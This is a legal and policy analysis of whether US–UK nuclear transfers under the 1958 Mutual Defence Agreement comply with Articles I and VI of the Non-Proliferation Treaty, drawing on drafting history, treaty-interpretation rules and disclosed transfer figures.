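# US–UK Nuclear Transfers, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Renewals of the Mutual Defence Agreement

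## The two treaties and the dispute between them

Under the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement (MDA), the United States and the United Kingdom exchange nuclear weapon design information, nuclear materials and weapon parts. Both countries are also parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Under the NPT, most states renounce nuclear weapons, while five states that have them accept duties on transfer and disarmament. Critics have argued since at least the 1980s that the two treaties are incompatible, which both governments deny.

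### The NPT bargain

In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously passed a resolution, proposed by Ireland, that outlined what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States with nuclear weapons would not give other states control of them or the information needed to make them, and those other states would not acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union did most of the drafting as co-chairs of an eighteen-nation disarmament committee, and in August 1967 they tabled identical texts. "Aims, Limitations and Achievements" (*New Left Review*, 2008), by the physicist Norman Dombey, traces this history. The texts required strikingly little of the states that already had the bomb, which only had to agree not to pass weapons on or help others get them. All other states would forgo nuclear weapons and open their civil nuclear plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

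At a conference in March 1967, the Polish representative, Andrzej Konopacki, asked what the non-nuclear countries would receive in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. His only answer was that every state would be safer if the weapons did not spread. U Maung Maung of Burma wanted the treaty itself to list definite steps, including a complete test ban, an end to making fissile material for weapons and the eventual destruction of all stockpiles. Instead of that list, the non-nuclear states got Article VI, which first appeared in the draft of January 1968 and commits every party to negotiate about disarmament. Article IV also affirms their right to civil nuclear energy and promises them a share in the technology.

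How good a bargain this was remains in dispute, and that disagreement underlies the arguments critics and governments make about the MDA. Chinkin and Arimatsu (2025), in *Legality Under International Law of the United Kingdom's Purchase of US F35A*, an opinion for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, treat Article VI as the concession that secured the whole treaty, one the two superpowers had in effect no choice but to make. Dombey, examining the same negotiations, calls the treaty lop-sided and finds no specific disarmament requirement in it. The record partly supports both views. The non-nuclear states insisted on something in return for renouncing nuclear weapons, but they finally accepted a promise to negotiate.

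The parties to the NPT, who now number 191, extended it indefinitely in 1995. Amending it requires the votes of a majority of them, including all five nuclear-weapon states. The parties have never amended the treaty, so any argument about what it permits is about the wording agreed in 1968.

### Articles I, II, VI and IX(3)

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it built nuclear weapons later. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only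 by accepting the obligations of a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it has not joined.

Whether a state counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty depends only on a past event, not on whether it designed its weapons alone or could maintain them without help. Britain exploded its first bomb in 1952, so it qualifies however much it has since come to rely on American designs and parts.

Article I places two obligations on the nuclear-weapon states. Under the first, here called the transfer clause, each undertakes "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever" nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices or control over them, "directly, or indirectly". This covers every recipient, including close allies, but applies only to weapons, devices and control. Under the second, the assistance clause, each undertakes "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to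 make or acquire any of these. This covers almost any kind of help, but only to non-nuclear-weapon states. Neither clause clearly prohibits one nuclear-weapon state from giving another help short of handing over a weapon. The treaty also does not define "nuclear weapon" or "transfer", which leaves unclear when a collection of parts counts as a weapon.

Under Article II, the counterpart for non-nuclear-weapon states, those states undertake not to receive such a transfer, not to make or acquire the weapons, and not to "seek or receive any assistance" in making them. Britain has no matching duty, because Article II does not apply to nuclear-weapon states. If American supplies to Britain do breach Article I, the breach is therefore primarily America's, a point that public argument about the MDA often misses. Britain could break the transfer clause itself only through what it sends to the United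 States.

Article VI binds all parties, both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. Each undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to halt the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and bring about nuclear disarmament. The parties must also negotiate a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which would also cover conventional arms. The article sets no limit on warheads and no deadline. The preamble is more ambitious, with goals that include the liquidation of all existing stockpiles and the "elimination from national arsenals" of nuclear weapons.

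### Why the United States and Britain made the MDA

British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the Second World War, and the British government expected the partnership to continue. Congress ended it with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which barred sharing nuclear weapon information with any other country. Britain went ahead alone, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and successfully testing a far more powerful hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress amended the law to allow cooperation with an ally that had already made substantial progress of its own. The two governments signed the MDA on 3 July 1958, and it came into force a month later. Its text, which the British government published as *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), repeats the legal condition in the preamble, which states that both countries "have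 made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".

So the agreement depended from the start on Britain already being a nuclear power. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a Ministry of Defence official, made the same point in October 2024 to the House of Lords International Agreements Committee, whose *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024) includes his evidence. He said the United States has no comparable agreement with any other country. He also accepted that Britain receives more material and goods under the agreement than it sends, and that the agreement has saved Britain a great deal of money, but he would not put a figure on either.

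The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S.-UK Mutual Defense Agreement fact sheet* (2024) lists among the cooperation's present priorities support for "current and future atomic weapon systems" and the modernisation of design, engineering and production capabilities. The agreement has excluded the weapons themselves since 1958, and Article V provides that under it "there will be no transfer by either Party of atomic weapons".

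### What critics and governments say

The Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* reported that seven members of Parliament put down a motion for a debate in September 2024, when the two governments were about to make the whole agreement permanent. The motion, UK Parliament's *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), eventually drew 27 signatures. It sums up the critics' case that an indefinite commitment to collaborate on nuclear weapons violates both countries' obligations under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids transfer, and Article VI, which requires negotiations on disarmament.

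Britain replies, in the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, that the MDA does not provide for the transfer of nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices or control over them, and that cooperation under it is therefore consistent with the NPT. This answers the transfer clause. The answer to the assistance clause is that it prohibits only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, and Britain is a nuclear-weapon state. Neither point addresses Article VI. On that article, Pitt-Rashid told the Lords committee that Britain remains committed to pursuing negotiations in good faith, but when a member asked what it had done in the previous ten years, he offered to write with the details.

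Critics do not all make the same case. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on transfer* states without qualification that the United States violates Article I's ban on transfer by exporting the key components of Britain's nuclear arsenal. Its list of components includes the Trident missiles, which Britain leases under a separate agreement, so the charge extends beyond the MDA. The barrister Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin, a professor of international law, were much more careful in their July 2004 joint advice to three campaign groups, the Acronym Institute's *Mutual Defence Agreement and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. They thought it "strongly arguable" that renewing the MDA would breach the NPT, but they based this view on Article VI. On Article I, they reported and did not really contest the opinion of several commentators that the wording does not cover help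 short of an actual transfer. Opponents of the agreement had engaged these lawyers, so their failure to press the objection most natural to a layman is some evidence that the text of Article I is hard to use against the MDA.

### How lawyers read a treaty

Articles 31 and 32 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) set out the rules for settling such a question. Strictly, the convention does not govern the NPT, because it came into force only in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties. The United States has also never joined it. But the International Court of Justice has repeatedly accepted the two articles as a statement of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention, and both sides of the MDA dispute can use them to argue their case.

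The general rule in Article 31 is that a treaty must be interpreted in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. The context includes the preamble. The interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and any later practice in applying it that establishes such an agreement. If the parties intended a word to have a special meaning, the interpreter uses that meaning instead of the ordinary one.

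Article 32 treats the negotiating history and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty as supplementary. An interpreter may use them to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning where Article 31 leaves it "ambiguous or obscure" or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. A diplomat's statement in 1968 about what Article I allowed therefore cannot simply override the article itself.

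Treaty interpretation weighs different kinds of evidence together, rather than ranking them so that each overrides the one below. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, adopted conclusions on the subject, which are annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018). They describe interpretation as "a single combined operation" that gives each kind of evidence its appropriate emphasis. *International law rules on treaty interpretation* makes much the same point, except that it gives the text the most weight.

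Two of the Commission's conclusions bear directly on the MDA. The first is that silence by other parties may amount to acceptance of a practice, but only "when the circumstances call for some reaction". This helps the two governments if other NPT members knew of the transfers and ought to have protested, but less if those members did protest or had no particular occasion to. The second is that a decision of a conference of the parties can count as a later agreement on a treaty's meaning, in so far as it expresses agreement in substance on how to interpret the treaty. This applies to the Review Conference, where NPT parties examine how the treaty is working, normally every five years. Singh and Chinkin relied on this kind of agreement, giving the declarations of the 2000 Review Conference more weight than the drafting history. This strengthened Article VI, which the declarations covered in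 some detail, and left Article I largely unchanged.

Pitt-Rashid also reminded the Lords committee that the MDA is older than the NPT. This is a weak legal defence. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, when all the parties to an earlier treaty also join a later one on the same subject, the earlier treaty applies only so far as it is compatible with the later. Singh and Chinkin argued that each renewal of the MDA made a new treaty, which would place it after the NPT. Under Article 41, two parties would then be barred from modifying a multilateral treaty between themselves in a way that the treaty prohibits. The two treaties may not share a subject, and these articles may not be customary law. But whichever treaty is treated as the earlier one, the MDA has to be compatible with the NPT in substance. The MDA's age is more useful as evidence of what the NPT was meant to allow, since the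 drafters of 1968 knew of the Anglo-American arrangement, which was then ten years old.

The rules of treaty interpretation do not guarantee an answer. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, Hood (2025) applied them to a related question, whether Articles I and II allow the United States to station nuclear bombs in the territory of NATO allies. Hood found deep ambiguity in the text's ordinary meaning, its drafting history and later practice.

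### The absence of a ruling

No court appears to have ruled on whether the MDA is compatible with the NPT. The NPT has no procedure for settling disputes about its meaning. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a non-nuclear-weapon state to the Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement, but it has no role when someone accuses a nuclear-weapon state of breaking Article I or Article VI. British courts are unlikely to decide the question, because a treaty creates no rights in British law until Parliament legislates to give it effect.

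The issue came closest to a judgment in a case that the Marshall Islands brought against Britain at the International Court of Justice over the duty to negotiate disarmament. The United States had tested nuclear weapons in the islands in the 1940s and 1950s. In October 2016 the Court declined to consider the merits because it found that no legal dispute had existed between the two states when the case began. The judges split eight to eight on that point, and the president's casting vote decided it.

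## What the Mutual Defence Agreement allows the two states to transfer

The U.S. Department of Energy counts ten amendments to the 1958 agreement. The latest, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), replaced several of the main articles. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, compiled the current full text in *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024).

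Three articles of the agreement authorise transfers. Article II covers information, Article III covers naval reactors and their fuel, and Article III bis covers weapon parts and nuclear materials. The articles differ in which state may make the transfer, for what purpose, and who decides on it.

### Information

Article II gives two permissions. Under paragraph A, each state gives the other whatever secret nuclear information they jointly decide is necessary for making defence plans, training people to use atomic weapons and defend against them, assessing what enemies could do, developing delivery systems, or designing military reactors.

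The first four purposes on that list also appear, almost word for word, in the agreement under which the United States gives atomic information to its NATO allies (Overheid.nl, 1965). But the NATO agreement covers only information, and it bars the United States from transferring even the non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons.

Paragraph B goes much further, covering information about atomic weapons themselves and about the properties, production and processing of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium). The information must be necessary to improve the recipient's "atomic weapon design, development or fabrication capability". The procedure also differs. The originating state, which supplies the information, must consult the recipient but then decides alone.

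France has never had as broad a nuclear agreement with the United States as Britain has. *US-UK nuclear weapons collaboration under the Mutual Defence Agreement* (Chamberlain, Butler and Andrews, 2004), a critical study for the British American Security Information Council, compared the two arrangements. A 1985 amendment to the Franco-American agreement allowed exchanges on weapon design, but only to improve the safety and security of the recipient's nuclear activities.

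Much of the exchange with Britain takes place in Joint Working Groups, in which scientists from the two weapons programmes meet on a particular subject. Chamberlain and colleagues used ministers' answers to Parliament to compile a list of subjects going back to 1973, including warhead physics, warhead electrical components, manufacturing practices and the computer codes used in developing weapons. They counted 43 groups over thirty years, 16 of which still existed in 2004. The groups continued to cover design work after Britain stopped testing weapons. A ministerial answer in Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, lists warhead physics and nuclear weapons engineering among their subjects since 1997.

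*UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987*, an internal British memorandum, describes how the United States used its discretion. The air commodore who signed it, a member of the staff of the chief of the defence staff, wrote that the exchange depended heavily on what the Americans thought of British capability. During a pause in British testing, which he dated from 1963 to 1971, the United States withdrew its help on everything except basic technology. It restored and extended the exchange on design after Britain resumed testing. Britain then showed that it could complete the warhead for Chevaline, its upgrade of the Polaris missile system, on its own. In his view, this and later tests of advanced designs gave Britain access to the nuclear side of the American Trident system. Britain thus received more help when it had demonstrated more capability, although the wording of paragraph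 B alone might suggest that a weaker recipient would need more.

### Naval reactors and fuel

Article III covers the nuclear reactors that power the submarines carrying Britain's nuclear missiles. Either state may sell the other complete naval propulsion plants, spare parts, reactor cores and fuel. It may also supply the information needed to design, build, operate, maintain and dispose of them. The seller can be the government or a company it authorises, and the buyer can be a government or anyone it designates. The two states agree on what to sell, on terms acceptable to the seller.

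A separate paragraph allows either state to transfer materials for naval reactors, including enriched uranium. The recipient pays the fair market price of comparable uranium, or an agreed price where no commercial market exists. The article also lets the two states share methods of reprocessing used naval fuel to recover usable uranium.

The United States has used this article to supply Britain. The Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* records that after 1958 it transferred a nuclear plant, with fuel, for a British submarine. Britain could not supply the United States in the same way until the 2024 amendment, and Pitt-Rashid told the Lords International Agreements Committee that Britain had no current programme to do so. He also expected Britain to make "great use of US technology" in the Dreadnought class, its next missile submarines, although the reactor vessel would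 be British.

### Weapon parts and nuclear materials

Article III bis is the most contentious of the three. Its paragraphs A, B and C govern what the United States may send to Britain, and paragraph D governs transfers in the other direction.

Paragraph A allows the United States to supply non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons, and other non-nuclear parts of weapons systems that involve Restricted Data, the American legal category for secrets about weapon design and nuclear materials. In both cases the stated purpose is to improve Britain's "state of training and operational readiness". This purpose probably rules out very little, because any part that keeps a warhead fit for service improves operational readiness.

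The third item in paragraph A, usually cited as III bis A(3), covers source material (chiefly natural uranium), by-product material such as tritium, special nuclear material, and "other material". The United States may supply any of these "for research on, development of, or use in atomic weapons", so it may give Britain plutonium or highly enriched uranium for British warheads. As under Article II, the United States must first consult Britain and then determine that the transfer is necessary to improve Britain's ability to design, develop or make weapons.

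Parliament could not easily have learned this from the explanatory memorandum to the 2024 amendment. In it, the Ministry of Defence described the MDA as governing submarine propulsion technology, "atomic information and material", and "the transfer of non-nuclear components to the UK". Each phrase is accurate, but the memorandum never explains that the material may be for use in weapons, and the only weapon-related goods it describes as coming to Britain are non-nuclear. Pitt-Rashid's opening summary to the Lords committee had the same omission. The Arms Control Association's *UK-U.S. Set to Extend Nuclear Pact*, a short news item on the 2004 renewal, was more direct, stating that the agreement permits transfers of plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

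Paragraph B allows the United States to supply special nuclear material for military "utilization facilities", which in practice are mainly reactors. Paragraph C allows it to supply enriched uranium, or arrange enrichment services, "for military purposes". Because it has no test of necessity and specifies no narrower purpose, paragraph C is the broadest permission in the article.

Paragraph D, which covers transfers from Britain to the United States, is about as broad. It allows Britain to send nuclear materials and equipment for military purposes, and Article XI defines "equipment" to include non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons. Each state may therefore send the other non-nuclear weapon parts, although the explanatory memorandum mentions only those sent to Britain.

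All four paragraphs say that the United States or Britain "shall transfer" its listed items to the other, but only in quantities, at times and on terms that "may be agreed". Neither state therefore has to ship anything until they have agreed on a shipment. The U.S. Department of State's *US/UK Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1979), a one-page briefing, likewise explained that the agreement permits transfers but does not commit either side to make them. It added, "We weigh each British request on its merits."

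Article III bis also requires the recipient to use transferred material only for the purpose for which it received it. But if the material has lost its identity by being mixed with the recipient's own, the recipient may use the mixture for something else, provided it keeps an equivalent amount for the original purpose. It may therefore be impossible, even in principle, to establish that the uranium in a particular British warhead came from the United States.

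Under the other rule, a state that wants to buy materials or components for making atomic weapons from a supplier in the other's territory must inform the other government. That government can then check whether the purchase involves information exchanged under the MDA and, if so, whether the purchase complies with its own laws. So the agreement also anticipates that Britain will buy weapon components directly from American companies.

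### The limits on transfers

The main prohibition is in Article V(B), which bars both states from transferring atomic weapons. Article XI defines an atomic weapon as any device using atomic energy whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a weapon prototype or a weapon test device, or to help develop one. This includes hydrogen bombs, and it prevents the United States from giving Britain a complete device merely to test. The definition excludes the means of transporting or propelling the device if that is a separable part, so a missile without its warhead is not an atomic weapon under the MDA.

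The definition does not specify how complete a set of parts must be to count as a device. The agreement bans the transfer of a finished weapon but permits the transfer of design information, the materials that go inside the weapon and its non-nuclear parts. These terms do not settle whether the NPT sets the same limit.

The agreement defines non-nuclear parts as parts that are specially designed for atomic weapons, are not in general use in other products, and contain no special nuclear material. An ordinary bolt or commercial microchip is outside this category, even if it is used in a warhead, because it is in general use in other products.

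The plutonium core of a warhead, which weapon designers call the pit, is a more important case. A finished pit is clearly not a non-nuclear part, but it is not obviously a complete device either. It is unclear whether the United States could supply one under III bis A(3), as special nuclear material for use in weapons, because Article XI does not define special nuclear material and nothing else in the agreement settles whether the term covers metal already shaped into a component. The usual short description of the MDA, that it allows parts but not weapons, leaves out this case.

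Article I requires the originating state to determine, before any exchange or transfer, that the cooperation will promote its own defence and security and will not put them at "unreasonable risk". Both states must also be taking part in an international arrangement for their mutual defence, such as NATO. No outside body reviews the judgement about risk, and the article does not require either state to consider the effect on other countries or on the spread of nuclear weapons. The preamble recognises that the spread of atomic weapons technology endangers both states, and Article V obliges each to follow its own laws, but neither gives a third state any say in a transfer.

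Article VII sets stricter limits on passing things on. Neither state may give a third country or an international organisation any information, material or equipment it received from the other, with three exceptions. First, the recipient may do so if the originating state has authorised it and confirmed that its own legal requirements have been met. Second, the recipient may share information, or access to materials or equipment, if the originating state has already given the same third party the same thing and has told the recipient so. Third, the recipient may pass on some mixed material if it keeps an equivalent amount.

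This gives the United States considerable influence over Britain's nuclear relations with other countries. Chamberlain and colleagues give the example of France, with which Britain also holds regular talks on nuclear weapons science. British scientists cannot share what they have learned from the Americans unless the United States agrees, so as American cooperation with France grew in the 1990s, Britain could cooperate more with France too. The United States likewise needs British consent to pass on British information, but the rule probably constrains Britain more because Britain receives more than it gives.

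### The separate agreement on Polaris and Trident

Britain acquires the missiles that carry its warheads under the Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963, not the MDA. The sales agreement originally covered Polaris, Britain's first submarine-launched missile, and in September 1980 the two governments agreed to apply it to Trident as well. The 1987 memorandum quotes the agreement's central undertaking, that the United States will provide "missiles (less warheads), equipment, and supporting services". The air commodore described the sales agreement as "not an agreement concerned with nuclear matters".

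That is legally correct, but in practice the two agreements depend on each other. A missile is of no use to Britain without a warhead that fits it, and the MDA allows exchanges of information for purposes that include developing delivery systems compatible with the weapons they carry. According to the memorandum itself, documents exchanged alongside the 1963 agreement created a link between the two.

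The Mk4A aeroshell, an upgraded American casing that protects a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere, could plausibly count as a specially designed non-nuclear part under the MDA, or as equipment supplied with the missile under the Polaris Sales Agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Delays, Deferment, and Continuous at-Sea Deterrence* describes how Britain refurbished its warheads to fit the aeroshell, work that finished in 2023. The distinction matters to an argument about whether the MDA is lawful, though it matters little to people who object to Britain's reliance on American hardware.

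### How much the two states have transferred

The best and oldest figures for nuclear material come from a 2001 Ministry of Defence account, which Chamberlain and colleagues quote. The ministry disclosed that Britain supplied the United States with about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1960 and 1979 in three exchanges, known as Barters A, B and C. In return, Britain received 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of a warhead, and 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, all for defence purposes. The plutonium for Barters A and C came from the military production reactors at Calder Hall and Chapelcross, while civil power reactors produced some of the plutonium for Barter B.

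Through the barters, the two states used the agreement to exchange weapon-usable material on a large scale, and Britain was a major supplier. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so 5.4 tonnes would be enough for several hundred. The period runs past March 1970, when the NPT came into force, but the totals do not show how much was transferred after that date. Smaller transfers continued later. According to the 1987 memorandum, Britain had recently lent the United States some tritium because American production had fallen, though the amount was a very small share of American needs.

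Travel is the only public measure of the exchange of information. Ministers told Parliament that British personnel made 237 visits to the United States under the MDA in 2002, including 182 by staff of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and makes British warheads. American officials made 103 visits to AWE that year. Although AWE staff made more visits, fewer people went from AWE to the United States (313) than came to AWE (485).

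A later answer, covering the twelve months to March 2004, listed 219 British visitors to Los Alamos, 205 to Sandia and 116 to Lawrence Livermore, the three American weapons laboratories, though these figures count some people more than once. The minister said that Britain's contact with the laboratories might also include placing "specific work packages" with them, so British money may pay for work done there. He withheld the details on grounds of national security. The figures are good evidence of close and regular contact, but they don't show what the scientists told each other.

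The most recent figures are for parts. In July 2024 the Nuclear Information Service, a British group that monitors the country's nuclear weapons programme, published a briefing on the MDA. Salisbury CND's *Briefing on US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), a local campaign group's notice of it, gives its main finding as 955 non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons sent from the United States to Britain in 2020–23. The figure matches the annual totals that the Ministry of Defence (2024) had released that April in reply to a freedom of information request:

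| Year | United States to Britain | Britain to United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 128 | 14 |
| 2021 | 271 | 25 |
| 2022 | 302 | 31 |
| 2023 | 254 | 38 |
| Total | 955 | 108 |

The ministry's description is broader than the campaigners'. Its figures cover parts of nuclear weapons "and weapons systems", so some of the 955 parts may not belong to warheads. The person who made the request had suggested a submarine sonar component as a possible example. The ministry counted single items, so a small fitting and a major assembly would each count as one. It declined to explain what the parts were for, because finding out would have cost more than the law requires it to spend on a request. The table shows that parts move in both directions every year, with about nine coming to Britain for every one that leaves, but not how far British warheads depend on them.

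Six months after this letter, Pitt-Rashid told the Lords committee that he did not think the ministry could quantify the flows under Article III bis, although it had already done so for parts.

There is no comparable disclosure about recent transfers of nuclear materials. According to an article reposted by Salisbury CND (2024), governments have long refused to reveal how much nuclear material the United States has provided for British warheads, or at what cost. Flights are the main outward sign of these transfers. Official answers suggest that an average of four or five flights a year carry special nuclear material, according to Salisbury CND's *Nuclear transports*. The ministry has refused to disclose the types or quantities on board, arguing that this would make the deterrent less effective. The article suggests that the cargo probably includes tritium, plutonium, highly enriched uranium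 and warhead components, which is a reasonable inference given what the agreement permits. The U.S. Department of Energy also lists the "nuclear material streams" that support both countries' deterrents among the priorities for the cooperation.

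## Whether the transfers break Article I

The transfers that the MDA allows are lawful under the wording of Article I. The article's transfer clause does not cover the warhead designs, non-nuclear parts and highly enriched uranium sent to Britain, because they are not weapons. Its assistance clause does not cover them either, because Britain is a nuclear-weapon state. The drafters seem to have left this gap on purpose, and the evidence for that is better than the two governments' brief statements suggest. The strongest of the critics' several replies is the argument about sets of parts.

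### What the transfer clause counts as a weapon

The drafters of the NPT considered defining "nuclear weapons" but never did. In March 1966 the United States put the term into its draft with a blank after it, and told the negotiating committee that a definition was necessary but could wait. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) is the fullest account of these negotiations, in which Shaker took part as a member of the Egyptian delegation. He reports an explanation from Mason Willrich, a former lawyer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who thought a definition might have drawn attention to how much the Soviet Union had conceded over American nuclear arrangements in NATO.

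In practice, the United States supplied the definition of "nuclear weapons". Its allies wanted to know what the draft treaty would let them do, and it answered them in a short paper of four questions and answers. There it explained that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted", and that "nuclear weapons" meant bombs and warheads. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear…* (Alberque, 2017) prints the paper and reports that William Foster, the chief American negotiator, gave it to his Soviet counterpart on 28 April 1967. The Soviet side received it without comment and did not raise the subject again in the negotiations.

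Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, repeated these answers to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1968, testifying that the treaty "does not deal with, and therefore does not prohibit" the transfer of delivery vehicles, so long as no bombs or warheads go with them. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had told Congress much the same about nuclear-powered submarines in 1966, reasoning that the reactor only propels the vessel. Willrich reached the same view in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1968. He wrote that the drafters meant to exclude delivery and propulsion systems and to limit the term to "the warhead or bomb". Singh and Chinkin quote this passage in their advice, which the Acronym Institute published.

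Rusk's testimony is weaker legal evidence than its frequent quotation suggests. Hood points out that the United States published its interpretation eight days after the treaty opened for signature, by which time 56 states had signed. A statement to one country's legislature counts as negotiating history only if it reflects an understanding that all the negotiating states shared. Nicholas Katzenbach, Rusk's deputy, conceded in April 1968 that the Soviet Union could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations.

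Hood writes about the stationing of American bombs in allied countries, which other states disputed from the start. But the American reading has independent support when applied to missiles. The US Atomic Energy Act excludes the means of delivery from its definition of an atomic weapon if it can be separated from the device. So does the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states concluded in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. A diplomat in 1968 who took "nuclear weapon" to mean the warhead alone was following common usage.

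The testimony also covers less of the MDA than is often assumed. It explains why the United States may lease Trident missiles to Britain, but that lease falls under a different agreement. It does not discuss sending Britain warhead parts, plutonium or designs. The legal case for those transfers depends on the narrow meaning of "weapon" and, above all, on the assistance clause.

The ban on transferring "control" adds little here, because supplying a part or a drawing does not give up control under the definition Shaker adopts from the law professor Eric Stein. Under that definition, a state gives up control if it hands over custody of its weapons, gives others enough access to take them away, or surrenders the final decision to fire them.

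Even so, the transfer clause does restrict what the United States can do for Britain. The Irish resolution of 1961 had not envisaged any ban on transfers between nuclear powers, but the NPT bars transfers to "any recipient whatsoever". The United States therefore may not give Britain a finished warhead, and it could not avoid the ban by having a company deliver one. Egypt proposed an amendment to cover private firms, which the Americans and Soviets rejected as unnecessary, but Shaker concludes that a state would in any case be responsible for a violation by anyone under its jurisdiction. The position of private firms is relevant because the MDA anticipates that Britain will buy some weapon components directly from American suppliers.

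### Why the assistance clause leaves Britain out

The assistance clause does not mention help to another nuclear-weapon state, and Shaker is certain that the treaty allows such help. He cites official statements saying so, including one in the negotiating committee in February 1968, and testimony that American officials gave the Senate in 1969. He concludes that the drafters meant to let American cooperation with Britain continue. The US Atomic Energy Commission described that cooperation to the senators as help with designing, developing and making weapons, through technology, non-nuclear components and unfabricated nuclear material. The MDA allows very similar cooperation today.

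Two states complained about the gap in May 1968, while the UN General Assembly was debating the draft treaty. India objected that a nuclear-weapon state might receive help from another with more sophisticated weapons. Japan warned that the lack of a restriction should not be taken as implicit authorisation, and said that self-restraint would be in the spirit of the treaty.

These complaints are better evidence than Rusk's testimony because India and Japan made them in front of the other states, before the Assembly approved the text in June. Both assumed that the draft contained no such ban, and states that later signed could have known what they were accepting. Japan's warning is fair as a matter of policy, but states do not need explicit permission for what the treaty does not prohibit.

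Shaker disliked the result. He thought that help between nuclear-weapon states contributed to "vertical" proliferation, the growth and improvement of existing arsenals, and that banning it would have been a useful first step towards restricting them. His reading is more persuasive because he came from a non-aligned country, had watched the drafting and would have preferred a different treaty.

The critics' own lawyers read the clause the same way. Singh and Chinkin wrote that assistance which does not amount to a direct or indirect transfer of weapons or explosive devices does not contravene the wording of Article I. They added only that this depends on how one interprets "weapons" and "devices". They too cited Willrich's article for the point that nuclear-weapon states may assist one another.

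The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 imposes one limit on this freedom. It forbids its parties to help any country carry out nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water. Rusk acknowledged to the Senate that this would restrict American aid to an ally that carried out such tests.

### Seven items tested against Article I

The table below applies both clauses to seven items. "Allowed" means only that Article I does not prohibit the transfer. Other treaties or national laws may still prohibit it. References to the MDA follow the current text, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*.

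| Item | Place in the MDA | To a nuclear-weapon state | To a non-nuclear-weapon state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile without a warhead | None; Britain leases Trident under the Polaris Sales Agreement | Allowed | Allowed, on the American reading |
| Non-nuclear part of a warhead | Article III bis A(1) | Allowed | Barred by the assistance clause |
| Highly enriched uranium | Article III bis A(3) and C; Article III(B) for naval fuel | Allowed | Barred if for weapons; allowed for peaceful use under inspection |
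| Tritium | Article III bis A(3) | Allowed | Barred if for weapons; allowed for civil use |
| Warhead design | Article II(B) | Allowed | Barred by the assistance clause |
| Naval reactor | Article III(A) | Allowed | Allowed, though its fuel raises questions about inspection |
| Complete warhead | Prohibited by Article V(B) | Barred by the transfer clause | Barred by the transfer clause |

A non-nuclear part cannot explode by itself, so the transfer clause does not cover it. But Foster told the Senate in 1968 that making components relevant only to a nuclear explosive would count as "manufacture", which Article II prohibits for non-nuclear-weapon states. Supplying such a component to one of these states would therefore be assisting in manufacture.

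Uranium is harder to classify because it has peaceful uses. Foster said that neither enriching it nor stockpiling it for a peaceful programme would break the treaty, so long as inspectors had access. Tritium also has civil uses, but it is not a fissionable material, so the inspections that the NPT requires for uranium and plutonium do not automatically cover it. Whether a tritium shipment is lawful therefore depends almost entirely on its purpose, which is difficult for outsiders to verify.

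The entry for missiles is open to challenge. Supplying a missile helps a state to deliver a nuclear weapon, not to make one. But the assistance clause also prohibits a nuclear-weapon state from encouraging or inducing others to acquire nuclear weapons, and supplying a missile that made military sense only with a nuclear warhead might do that. Rusk's testimony does not address this possibility. The entry for naval reactors is relevant to the American and British plan to supply submarines to Australia, which the next section covers.

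Whether transferring four of the seven items breaks Article I depends on who receives them. If Britain had exploded its first bomb in 1968 instead of 1952, it would have been a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and the United States could not legally have given it the same designs and parts.

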